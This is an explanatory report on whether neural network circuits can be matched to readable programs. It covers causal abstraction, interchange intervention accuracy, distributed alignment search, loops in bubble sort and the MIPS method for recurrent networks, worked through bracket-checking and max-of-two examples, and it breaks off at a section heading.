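# Matching neural network circuits to programs with variables and control flow as a standard for understanding a model

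## What it means to say that a network runs a program

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of that computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. One proposed standard for such explanations requires an actual program, readable by people, whose variables correspond to parts of the network. It also requires evidence that changing a variable in the program has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network. Many explanations offer something weaker, and the differences are easy to miss without some vocabulary.

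### Inside a transformer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. Its parameters are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, and its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. The operations are arranged in layers, and each layer works on activations from earlier layers.

Current language models mostly use a design called the transformer. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, single brackets) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. The list starts out as a code for the token itself, and every layer adds something to it. If h stands for the residual streams of all the tokens together, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer, leaving out a rescaling step, as two additions:

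h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer adds its output to the stream, where later layers can use it. The stream may hold a few hundred numbers per token in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

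Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a set of weights, summing to one, over that token and the ones before it. It then takes a weighted average of what it extracted from these tokens and adds it to the current token's residual stream. If the weights are all equal, the head takes a plain average over the text so far. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) applies the same non-linear function to each token's stream separately, so it moves no information between tokens. "Neurons" usually refers to the units inside an MLP.

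Researchers often draw a network as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs (or smaller pieces) as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows earlier work in defining a circuit as a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour.

A program is an explicit procedure with named quantities, operations on them, and rules for which operation runs next. The program below checks whether the brackets in a string balance.

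```
depth = 0
for each symbol, left to right:
    if symbol is "(":  depth = depth + 1
    otherwise:         depth = depth - 1
    if depth < 0:      answer "unbalanced" and stop
if depth = 0:  answer "balanced"
otherwise:     answer "unbalanced"
```

`depth` is a variable because one step sets it and later steps read it. The loop and the "if" tests are control flow, the part of a program that determines which steps run and how often. On the string `())(`, the program stops at the third symbol, when `depth` falls to −1, even though the string has two opening and two closing brackets.

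### Networks as compiled software

The idea that a network might contain something like a program draws heavily on an analogy with compiled software. Software usually ships as a binary, which contains machine instructions without the names and comments its programmers wrote, and reverse engineers try to work out from the instructions what the program does. Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's parameters to such a binary. In this analogy, the architecture corresponds to the processor that executes the binary, the activations to the contents of memory, and a variable to a neuron or a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons.

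Olah emphasizes variables most. A line such as `y = x + 5` is useless to a reader who does not know what `x` and `y` stand for, and their meaning comes from how the rest of the program uses them. A reverse engineer starts with a block of memory and no names, and must decide where one variable ends and the next begins before asking what any of them means. Someone studying a network must do the same with thousands of activations. This is hard because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions instead of single neurons, and call a direction (or other structure) that stands for one concept a feature. Olah thinks finding features is arguably the central task of the field, ahead of tracing how they connect.

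The analogy with a compiled binary is imperfect because nobody wrote source code for a trained network, so there may be no short, readable program to recover. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that defy simple description. Researchers therefore have to establish case by case whether a given network runs a given program, and it helps to know what evidence would be enough.

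### Five claims about a bracket checker

Suppose a network labels strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced and is nearly always right. One might make at least five claims about it, each stronger than the one before.

The least demanding meaning is that the program above predicts the network's output. This behavioural match doesn't establish how the network computes its answers, because different procedures can give the same ones. For example, another procedure repeatedly deletes every adjacent pair `()` until nothing changes, then answers "balanced" if the string is empty. It agrees with the depth counter on every possible string but has no `depth` variable. Even perfect agreement on outputs therefore could not settle which of the two the network runs, if it runs either. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that two trained models can behave identically on a test while one relies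 on a robust method and the other on a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

The next claim is that some component matters. Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head, for example by replacing its output with its average output over many inputs, and accuracy drops sharply. This demonstrates that the head has a causal role, but not what it contributes. It might carry the nesting depth, the number of closing brackets, or only whether the string starts with the right symbol.

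A claim that the network represents a quantity supplies that content. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover the nesting depth from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded, but the network may never use it. Barez and colleagues therefore define a feature as one whose activation both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. Under that definition, the claim is stronger than the ablation result. If "represents" means only that a probe works, the claim is correlational, and I would be wrong to rank it above any causal result.

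Saying that a network runs a program also implies that a particular circuit produces the behaviour. Gao and colleagues tested this kind of claim by training small transformers on Python code while holding most of the parameters at zero, so that each neuron had few connections. One task was to decide whether a list should close with `]` or, if it was nested, with `]]`. They removed whatever the task did not need, which left a circuit of seven nodes and four edges, each node being as small as a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. Across their tasks, freezing everything outside such a circuit at its average value left performance intact, while removing only the circuit's nodes ruined it. By this ablation test, the circuit is both sufficient and necessary. Gao and colleagues consider this kind of ablation an imperfect measure, and want stricter causal tests before anyone has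 full confidence in the result.

The strongest claim is that a program describes the network's computation, meaning that the network stores a depth, updates it as the program specifies, and gets its answer by applying the program's test to that depth.

### Why a circuit is not yet a program

The graph of the list-closing circuit runs from the bracket's embedding through one attention head into the residual stream, and from there through a second head to the output. A reader can't predict from this graph alone what will happen on a list twice as long. To find out, Gao and colleagues had to work out what each part computes. They found that the first head weights all tokens about equally, so it averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole context. The network uses this average as its measure of depth, and the second head applies a threshold to it.

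Knowing that the network averages open brackets over the context makes it possible to predict a failure. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the context has eight tokens. One open bracket averages to 1/8 and two average to 1/4, so a threshold between these values separates flat lists from nested ones. If the nested list is stretched to sixteen tokens, its two brackets also average to 1/8, and the network should treat it as flat. The model did close long nested lists with a single bracket. It also treated a flat list as nested when a code comment before the list contained an unmatched open bracket. Ordinary transformers of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, so the weakness was not specific to the model's unusual training.

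Compare a network that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, trained to track which symbols may come next in a bracket string with nesting at most four deep. They translated it into four lines of a dialect of RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The first line averages over the string so far, just as the list-closing circuit does, and yields the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that begins every string. The second line compares these shares. It permits another opening bracket only when

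(opening − closing) < 4 × (start markers),

permits a closing bracket when opening ones are in the majority, and lets the string end when the two are equal. Each string has exactly one start marker, and its share shrinks with length at the same rate as a single bracket's does. Length cancels out of the comparison. The network had trained on strings of fewer than fifty symbols and still coped with strings of up to 150.

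Both networks average and then apply a threshold. Only one fails on long inputs, because the two thresholds compare different quantities. A diagram of the connections would not show this difference.

Huang and colleagues also object that circuits usually hold only for inputs of one length and one template. Their example is a network that copies a string in which no symbol repeats. The next symbol could be anywhere in the original string, so a circuit has to include an edge from every position to the prediction, even though most of these edges are unused on any given input. A program can cover every position with one operation that finds where the current symbol occurred before and takes the symbol after it.

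*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses "circuit" in a stricter sense. It requires a circuit to support counterfactual predictions, so that changing one internal variable while holding the rest as steady as possible shifts the behaviour in a predicted direction. A circuit that meets this requirement is closer to a program, but it may still have no explicit operations and no rules that cover inputs of every length.

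The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies them to neural networks, using a cash register as an example. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some notation and follows a procedure, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, it consists of gears or transistors. For brackets, the computational level is checking whether a string balances, and counting depth and deleting pairs are two algorithms for doing so. Both that paper and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) place circuit studies at the implementation level, whereas a program belongs to the algorithmic level. An explanation that joined the two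 levels would give the algorithm and identify which parts of the network carry it out.

### The standard and its three demands

The standard requires that joint explanation. First, the program must be readable. Otherwise, a line-by-line copy of the network's own arithmetic would meet the standard, because it is an exact procedure for what the network does, even though nobody understands it. Second, there must be an alignment map, a rule specifying which part of the activations stands for which program variable. (The term has nothing to do with aligning AI systems with human aims.) Third, the program and network must agree under internal changes, a requirement that the mathematical theory of causal abstraction makes exact.

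The bracket checker gives an example of such a change. When the depth-counting program runs on `(())`, `depth` is 2 after two symbols and returns to 0 by the end, so the program outputs "balanced". The string `()()` is also balanced, but its `depth` is 0 after two symbols. If we pause the run on `(())` after the second symbol and overwrite the 2 with this 0, the next closing bracket takes `depth` to −1, and the program outputs "unbalanced". We can make the same change in the network by having it process `(())` but replacing the activations that the map assigns to `depth` at that point with the ones the network computed on `()()`. If the network then outputs "unbalanced", it matches the program on a combination that neither string produces by itself. If it still outputs "balanced", something is wrong with the program or the map. Perhaps those activations merely vary with depth, and the network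 computes its answer another way.

A matching program is useful because nobody can test a network on every input. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of forty brackets, and far more possible inputs to a language model. Olah observes that programmers face the same problem and can handle it because code describes behaviour over a huge space of inputs while being much smaller than that space. The seven-line program gives the correct answer for all 1.1 trillion strings. If the network really computes its answer the same way, the program also tells us what the network will answer for each of them.

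## Testing two programs against a network that returns the larger of two numbers

The `depth` swap was one instance of a general test. A network with three hidden neurons is small enough to work through that test by hand, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Causal Abstraction*, a long treatment of the theory behind it. The network takes two positive numbers and returns the larger:

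```
Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
Y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
output = (Y1 + Y2 + Y3) / 2
```

ReLU keeps a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. On the input (5, 2), the hidden neurons have the values 3, 0 and 7, and the output is 5. Y1 and Y2 can't both be above zero, so their sum is always the distance between the two inputs. Adding that distance to the inputs' total gives twice the larger input.

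Here are two programs for the same job.

```
Program A
if x1 ≥ x2:  return x1
otherwise:   return x2

Program B
d = |x1 − x2|
return (x1 + x2 + d) / 2
```

Both programs are right on every pair of positive numbers, so we can't determine which one describes the network by comparing outputs. Program A, the one most programmers would write, has a branch, while program B has no control flow.

### Two routes to the same state

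Causal abstraction treats both the network and the program as causal models. A causal model M has a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and one mechanism per variable, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. Solve(M) is the list of values that satisfies all the mechanisms at once. Unless the model contains loops (covered in a later section), there is exactly one such list, and we find it by computing forward from the input. For the network on input (5, 2), the list is x1 = 5, x2 = 2, Y1 = 3, Y2 = 0, Y3 = 7, output = 5.

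An intervention i fixes some variables at chosen values by replacing their mechanisms with constants, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Solve(M, i) is the resulting list. Giving the model an input is also an intervention, because it fixes the input variables.

Write L for the network (the low-level model) and H for the program (the high-level one). An alignment map links them. For each program variable X, it picks out a group Π_X of network variables and a function π_X that translates the group's values into a value of X. The groups may not overlap, and network variables that stand for nothing in the program go into a discard group. For program B, a natural map discards Y3, pairs `d` with the group {Y1, Y2}, and translates by adding:

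π_d(Y1, Y2) = Y1 + Y2

Geiger and colleagues use these pieces to build a function τ that translates a complete state of the network into a state of the program, and a function ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the program. For instance, ω translates setting (Y1, Y2) to (0, 8) into setting `d` to 8. It covers only interventions that fix whole groups, because fixing Y1 alone does not determine `d`.

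The program H is a constructive abstraction of the network L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Solve(L, i)) = Solve(H, ω(i))

We can intervene in the network, let it finish and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and then run the program. Both routes must end in the same state every time.

This definition is not specific to neural networks. Beckers and Halpern introduced constructive abstraction in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), and in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern illustrate it with El Niño. Their detailed model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points in the Pacific, while the simple one has one variable for wind and one for sea temperature. They also explain that a model needs a list of allowed interventions because some make no sense at the higher level. For example, it is unclear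 what it would mean to change the temperature of an ideal gas while holding its pressure and volume fixed.

For a network, the awkward interventions are the arbitrary ones. We could set Y1 to −400, but the network never produces that value, so nothing tells us what it stands for. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for AI models it may be more natural to use only values that actually arise. An interchange intervention does so by copying. It takes a source input s and a set of variables X, and fixes X at the values it has when the model runs on s:

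IntInv(M, s, X) = the values of X in Solve(M, s)

The model then runs on another input, the base, with X held at those values. In the bracket example, `(())` was the base and `()()` the source. Copying also means we don't have to invent π for hidden variables, because the network's activations on an input represent the program variable's value on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the program variable, the map has already failed.

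Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of these swaps after which the two outputs agree:

IIA(H, L) = the probability that output(τ(Solve(L, i))) = output(Solve(H, ω(i)))

where i comes from a chosen distribution over interchange interventions. The working definition in *PLOT* (2026) is the same in substance, a fraction of base–source pairs, with the task determining what counts as agreement. When the source is always the same input as the base, a swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. Even with real swaps, IIA asks for less than constructive abstraction does. It takes only the output from the program and, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects, ignores the program's variables, mechanisms and causal graph.

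### From three neurons to a branch

Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment map is a combination of three simplifying operations. Marginalization removes a variable and connects its inputs directly to whatever it fed. A variable merge combines several variables into one, whose value is the list of their values. A value merge treats several values of one variable as the same value, which can lose information.

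Merging several values into one sometimes improves an explanation. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a crimson target. Naming crimson as the cause would be misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Merging the shades into a single value, "red", gives a better explanation.

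They then simplify the three-neuron network. Marginalizing Y3 leaves

output = (Y1 + Y2 + x1 + x2) / 2

A variable merge turns Y1 and Y2 into a single variable, which I'll write as W here. A value merge then reduces W to one bit, 1 if x1 ≥ x2 and 0 otherwise. (The printed rule tests whether Y1 ≥ 0, which is true of every ReLU output. Testing whether Y2 = 0 gives the intended split.) The output becomes

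output = W·x1 + (1 − W)·x2

This formula is program A, since it returns x1 when W is 1 and x2 when W is 0. The paper presents this branch as the final result of the simplification and as a constructive abstraction of the original network.

A swap calculated for this report, not taken from the paper, contradicts that. The network runs on (5, 2), but with Y1 and Y2 taken from its run on (1, 9), where they are 0 and 8. Y3 is still 7, so the output is (0 + 8 + 7)/2 = 7.5. In program B, the same swap sets `d` to 8 and gives (5 + 2 + 8)/2 = 7.5. In program A, the swap copies only the result of the comparison, that the first number is not the larger, so A returns x2, which is 2.

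| Base | Source for Y1 and Y2 | Y1, Y2, Y3 | Network | Program B | Program A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | no swap | 3, 0, 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (5, 2) | (1, 9) | 0, 8, 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2 |
| (5, 2) | (2, 5) | 0, 3, 7 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The swap with (1, 9) sets the hidden neurons to 0, 8 and 7. Each value arises on some input, but the combination would require inputs of −0.5 and 7.5, and the network only takes positive numbers. A defender of program A might therefore call this swap unfair. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this general problem. The swap with (2, 5) avoids it, because the hidden neurons end up at 0, 3 and 7, exactly as in an ordinary run on (2, 5). This swap reverses the comparison and keeps the distance at 3. The network's output stays at 5, while program A's drops to 2.

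Choosing other neurons to represent the branch doesn't make the network match Program A. A match requires an output of 2 when the neurons' values are copied from the run on (1, 9) into the run on (5, 2), but the seven non-empty sets of hidden neurons give outputs of 3.5, 5, 6.5, 7.5, 9, 9 and 10.5.

The mistake is in the value merge, because the network's output depends on how far apart the inputs are and W keeps only which of them is larger. The variable `d` in program B also merges values, since it has the same value for (3, 0) and (0, 3), but the network adds Y1 and Y2, so nothing later in the computation depends on which pair it was. A value merge is safe when the merged values have the same effect on everything downstream. In an earlier version of the paper, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) gave a small example of an unsafe merge. X is 0 or 1, and Y is X + 2. If the map merges the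 two values of X, the simplified model can no longer determine Y.

The branch is still easy to read off the activations, even though the network doesn't use the result of the comparison. Y2 is 0 exactly when x1 ≥ x2, so a probe for whether x1 ≥ x2 could be right every time.

### When a yes-or-no variable does fit

A variable with two values can describe continuous activations correctly, and Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand where one does. The task is hierarchical equality. The input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and the answer is True if the two pairs are alike in whether they match. So two matching pairs give True, two mismatched pairs also give True, and one of each gives False. The program computes two intermediate variables:

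```
left  = (shape1 = shape2)
right = (shape3 = shape4)
return (left = right)
```

The network represents each shape by two numbers. In its first hidden layer, four neurons compute differences within the left pair and four compute differences within the right pair. If p is the total size of the left difference and q that of the right, the later layers compute

|p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q)

where ε is a small positive number. When both pairs match, p and q are 0 and so is the result. When only the left pair matches, p is 0 and the result is εq, which is above zero. When neither matches, the result is negative for small enough ε. A positive result therefore picks out exactly the inputs whose answer is False.

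The answer depends only on whether p is 0, even though the size of p varies with which shapes differ. So merging all the non-zero sizes into "no match" is safe, unlike the merge that produced program A.

The alignment map pairs `left` with the first four neurons and `right` with the other four. There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Swapping one variable requires a base input and one source input, which gives 81² = 6,561 combinations. Swapping both requires a base and two sources, which gives 81³ = 531,441. The program and network match in every case, in both their intermediate variables and their outputs, and Geiger and colleagues supply code that verifies this.

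One of these swaps uses (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) as its base and (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle) as its source. Each input has one matching pair, so the answer to each is False. Copying `right` from the source into the base makes both variables True, and the program and the network both now return True.

### Finding variables in a trained network

In the hand-built network, we know where to look. After training, we usually don't, and a variable may not occupy any particular set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that computes "x1 and x2" for inputs of 0 or 1:

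```
h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
answer true if h1 + h2 > 1.8
```

The obvious program stores each input in its own variable and returns true if both are 1. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first variable gives the program two 1s, so it returns true. If h1 stands for that variable, copying h1 gives h1 + h2 = 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network returns false, so the program looks wrong.

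But the two hidden neurons just hold the inputs, rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation before the swap, copy the first coordinate and then reapply the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs true. The variable was spread over both neurons, so a search restricted to whole neurons would have rejected a program that fits perfectly.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. A researcher freezes the network and the program, then picks a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. The method runs the network on many base–source pairs. For each pair, it rotates both sets of activations with a matrix R, replaces the base's coordinates for the chosen variable with the source's, rotates back and lets the network finish:

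new activations = R⁻¹(remaining coordinates of R(base) + swapped coordinates of R(source))

It compares the network's output with the program's output after the same swap, and adjusts only R by gradient descent, making many small changes that each reduce the difference between the two outputs.

Using DAS would not make program A match the network. When the base and source fall on the same side of the branch, swapping A's branch variable must leave the output unchanged. The maximum network's output is a fixed weighted sum of its hidden neurons, so swapping directions that meet this requirement for all such pairs can't change the output at all, even where A's output would change from 5 to 2.

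For hierarchical equality, Geiger, Wu and colleagues used random vectors in place of shapes and trained a three-layer network until it got every training input and every unseen input right. They then used DAS to compare the program above with two rivals that also solve the task. One rival's only variable is whether the left pair matches. The other stores only the identity of the first object and computes the rest in the last step. The table gives the best IIA for each program. Guessing would score about 0.50.

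| Variables in the program | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The program with both variables fits perfectly in layer 1. An exhaustive search over blocks of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60 there, and replacing the learned rotation with the closest assignment to single neurons reached 0.73. The left-pair program also scores high because it is a coarser description of the same computation, with `right` marginalized. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they are for the swaps that DAS trained on and each is the best of three runs. Even with those advantages, the same search found almost nothing in the bottom row.

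Geiger, Wu and colleagues then ran a second search within the coordinates they had found for "the left pair matches", to see whether these really held the identities of the objects. That search scored 0.51, so the network seems to have computed the relation and discarded the objects' identities.

The same check came out differently for BERT, an older language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", and adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction. The program therefore has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether there is a negation. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9. But within the coordinates for entailment, the second search found the identities of the individual words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. These coordinates therefore stored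 the two words rather than a yes-or-no value for entailment. Copying the words also copies their relation, so the swap worked even though BERT may not have computed the relation by layer 9.

DAS leaves the researcher to choose, among other things, the number of coordinates and how flexible the map may be. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns the number of coordinates during the search. As for the map, a rotation is a strict limit, but the method would work with any invertible function that gradient descent can adjust. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that the test becomes uninformative if the map has no limits, as a later section explains. There was a hint of this problem in the original experiments with random, untrained networks. DAS couldn't raise IIA above chance when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders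 of magnitude wider than the input.

### What an IIA of 0.9 leaves out

Constructive abstraction either holds or fails, and trained networks rarely satisfy it exactly. The usual fallback is a graded version, approximate abstraction. Geiger and colleagues define its score as

S over i from P of Sim(τ(Solve(L, i)), Solve(H, ω(i)))

The probability distribution P determines which interventions we try and how often. Sim measures how close the two resulting states are, and S is a statistic, such as the average, that reduces these comparisons to one number. IIA is the special case in which Sim is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for different ones, and S is the average. Beckers and colleagues instead take the largest distance over all interventions, which is useful when the worst case matters.

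These choices make a large difference, even for program A. On any swap of Y1 and Y2, its output differs from the network's by

½ × |(x1 − x2 in the base) − (x1 − x2 in the source)|

Suppose that the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 100 inputs and 10,000 base–source pairs. The table shows how program A does under different choices. (The calculation is again not from the paper.)

| Swaps tried | How we compare outputs | Result for program A |
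|---|---|---|
| Source same as base | share exactly equal | 100% |
| All pairs | share exactly equal | 6.7% |
| All pairs | share within 1 of each other | 33% |
| All pairs | average distance | 2.3 |
| All pairs | largest distance | 9 |

Program B gets 100% or a distance of 0 in every row. Program A also gets 100% agreement in the first row, so reporting only that figure would be accurate but would leave out the other rows.

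Measurements on trained networks vary in the same way. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) took a network that recognizes handwritten digits, cut one of its layers from 512 neurons to the 256 whose activations varied most, and used the smaller network as an explanation of the larger one. When each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time. At 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%. The measure of similarity also mattered, but only when more neurons were swapped. In one comparison at 50%, fidelity was 0.674 when measured by matching answers and 0.578 when measured by the distance between the networks' predicted probabilities. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions, with confidence intervals, but warns that a precise estimate doesn't show that the metric captures the mechanism.

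One variable's score also does little to predict another's. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to a well-known account, some attention heads suppress the repeated name and others copy the remaining one to the output. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), swaps at the copying heads had the predicted effect 99.5% of the time, while swaps at the suppressing heads did so 64.5% of the time. Suppression is the more interesting part of the account, because copying a name just before the output is close to copying the answer.

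Finally, an average IIA can combine inputs on which a program fits with inputs on which it doesn't. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 to compute (o1 and o2) or o3, where o1, o2 and o3 are simple comparisons between parts of the input. Activations at one position in layer 7 seemed to represent the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The researchers then sorted the inputs by which pairs could be swapped successfully and found two groups, with high IIA within each group and low IIA between them. "o1 and o2" was always false in one group and always true in the other.

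This is what we would expect if the activations carried only o3. When "o1 and o2" is false, the answer equals o3, so copying o3 has the same effect as copying the answer. When "o1 and o2" is true, the answer is true whatever o3 is, so swaps within that group always give the right answer. Swaps between groups can fail. If "o1 and o2" is true and o3 is false in the source, and the base comes from the other group, the program copies the answer, true, but the network receives only the false o3. Li and colleagues concluded that their program lacked a variable for "o1 and o2". When they added one, DAS found a near-perfect match for it at another position in the same layer.

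## Loops and branches in bubble sort and recurrent networks

Program B and the program for hierarchical equality run the same steps on every input. The bracket checker doesn't, because it repeats a step for each symbol and may stop early. A causal model has only variables and mechanisms, and nothing in it tracks which instruction comes next. To test whether a network has a loop or a branch, we first have to express loops and branches as variables and mechanisms.

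In the causal model, a branch becomes a variable that selects between values. For "if c, use u, otherwise use v", the variable's mechanism takes c, u and v as inputs and returns u when c is true and v when c is false. A processor would run only the branch that c selects, but the causal model computes both u and v every time.

A causal model represents a loop by copying the variables that the loop updates, once for each step. The bracket checker's `depth` becomes one variable per symbol, each computed from the previous one by the same mechanism. The number of steps depends on the input, but a causal model's set of variables is fixed, so the model needs a copy for every step that could run and an extra value, ⊥, that means "not in use". On `())(`, the checker stops at the third symbol, so the fourth copy of `depth` is ⊥.

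### Sorting three numbers

Geiger and colleagues build such a model for bubble sort. The algorithm compares the first two numbers in a list and swaps them if the left one is larger, then does the same with the second and third, and so on to the end. It repeats these passes until nothing needs swapping.

Each pass has its own row of variables. The X variables hold the list at the start of the pass, each Z holds the result of one comparison, and each Y holds the larger number, which goes on to the next comparison.

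```
left = X1 for the first comparison, the previous Y after that
Zi   = (left > X(i+1))
Yi   = left if Zi is true, otherwise X(i+1)
Xi in the next row = X(i+1) if Zi is true, otherwise left
```

The last place in the next row takes the final Y. (Some of the paper's printed formulas contain slips. In one case X and Y pick the same number. The rules here follow its verbal description.) On the list 5, 9, 2, the model runs like this:

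| Pass | X1, X2, X3 | Z1 | Y1 | Z2 | Y2 | Next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 9, 2 | 5 > 9: false | 9 | 9 > 2: true | 9 | 5, 2, 9 |
| 2 | 5, 2, 9 | 5 > 2: true | 5 | 5 > 9: false | 9 | 2, 5, 9 |
| 3 | 2, 5, 9 | 2 > 5: false | 5 | 5 > 9: false | 9 | 2, 5, 9 |

The full model has infinitely many variables, so it can take a list of any length. With three numbers, X4, Y3, Z3 and every variable to their right are ⊥. Once the list is sorted, all later passes copy it instead of becoming ⊥, and the output is the list on which two successive rows agree.

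### What a branch or a loop predicts

If a network runs this program, changing its counterpart of a branch variable must change which rule applies. Suppose we copy the first-pass value of Z1 from a run on 9, 5, 2, where Z1 is true, into the run on 5, 9, 2. The program then carries the left number, 5, and leaves 9 in first place. It next compares 5 with 2, so the second row becomes 9, 2, 5 instead of 5, 2, 9.

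The final output is still 2, 5, 9, because later passes repair the order. A flipped comparison changes only which of two numbers moves ahead, and no number is lost. If we scored interchange interventions on outputs alone, almost anything would therefore pass as the counterpart of Z1, including activations that have no effect. To test the branch, we have to check the next row, so the alignment map must cover the X variables too.

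The unselected value must have no effect on the result. In the first pass, Z1 is false and Y1 is 9. If we change X1 from 5 to 20 and hold Z1 at false so that the comparison doesn't change too, Y1 must stay at 9, even though 20 is larger. A network that carried 90% of the selected number plus 10% of the other would fail this test. It would carry 8.6 in the original run, which might be mistaken for 9, and 10.1 after the change.

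Finally, changing a loop's state must change how the loop continues. If we overwrite the second row (5, 2, 9) with 5, 7, 9, the program must output 5, 7, 9 and finish one pass sooner, because the new list is already in order.

Abstraction removes these tests one after another. Geiger and colleagues first marginalize the Y and Z variables, which leaves only the rows. Each place i except the last now gets its next value in a single step:

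next Xi = the smaller of X(i+1) and the largest of X1 to Xi

The last place gets the largest number in the list. We can still overwrite a row, but there are no comparisons left to flip. A network that computed all these maxima at once would fit just as well as one that compared neighbours in turn.

They then merge all the later rows, so that each place in the list has one variable containing its whole history. For 5, 9, 2, the first place has the history 5, 2, 2, …, the second has 2, 5, 5, … and the third has 9, 9, 9, …. The first two histories depend on each other, so the causal graph now contains a cycle. The program's loop didn't create a cycle while each pass had its own row, because the model still separated earlier steps from later ones. We can't compute forward through a cyclic model, and in general it may have one solution, several or none.

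The last step is a value merge that keeps only the number each history settles on (2, 5 and 9). The model now maps an unsorted list to a sorted one, so every correct sorting method fits it. A match with this model is a claim about behaviour and no longer about comparisons and passes.

### Networks that reuse their weights

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own parameters. In a single forward pass, it can run a loop only by repeating the loop's body in successive layers. Training may not make these copies identical, and the number of layers limits how many can fit. If each layer did one pass of bubble sort, twelve layers could sort any list of thirteen numbers but not every list of fourteen.

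A recurrent neural network (RNN) is closer to a loop. It reads its input one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates with the same weights at every step:

new state = f(old state, current item)
output = g(new state)

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) used this structure in an early attempt to turn trained networks into code automatically. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), first searches for the smallest RNN that performs a task perfectly on test data.

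The next step is to simplify the weights. Many sets of weights compute the same function, since f can rotate the hidden state and g can undo the rotation. MIPS applies a series of transformations that make the weights sparser or closer to whole numbers without changing the network's behaviour. The resulting program is easier to read. For the task of adding the last five numbers, the unsimplified network yielded lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. After simplification, the program stored the last five numbers in five variables and added them.

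MIPS then treats the network as a finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. It records the hidden states from many runs and looks for clusters or a regular grid. If there are four clusters, they may stand for two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling them and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. For grids, it uses a method Michaud and colleagues call an integer autoencoder. In one dimension, this finds the largest spacing that divides every gap between values evenly. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they become the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

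The tables for f and g now contain only bits or integers. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits each table, and MIPS inserts these formulas into a Python template that already contains the loop. The loop comes from the structure of RNNs, so the search only has to find the formulas.

The journal version of *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024) acknowledges that others had already extracted finite-state machines from RNNs. MIPS also converts the table of states into named variables and formulas, which a readable program requires.

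### The adder that MIPS extracted

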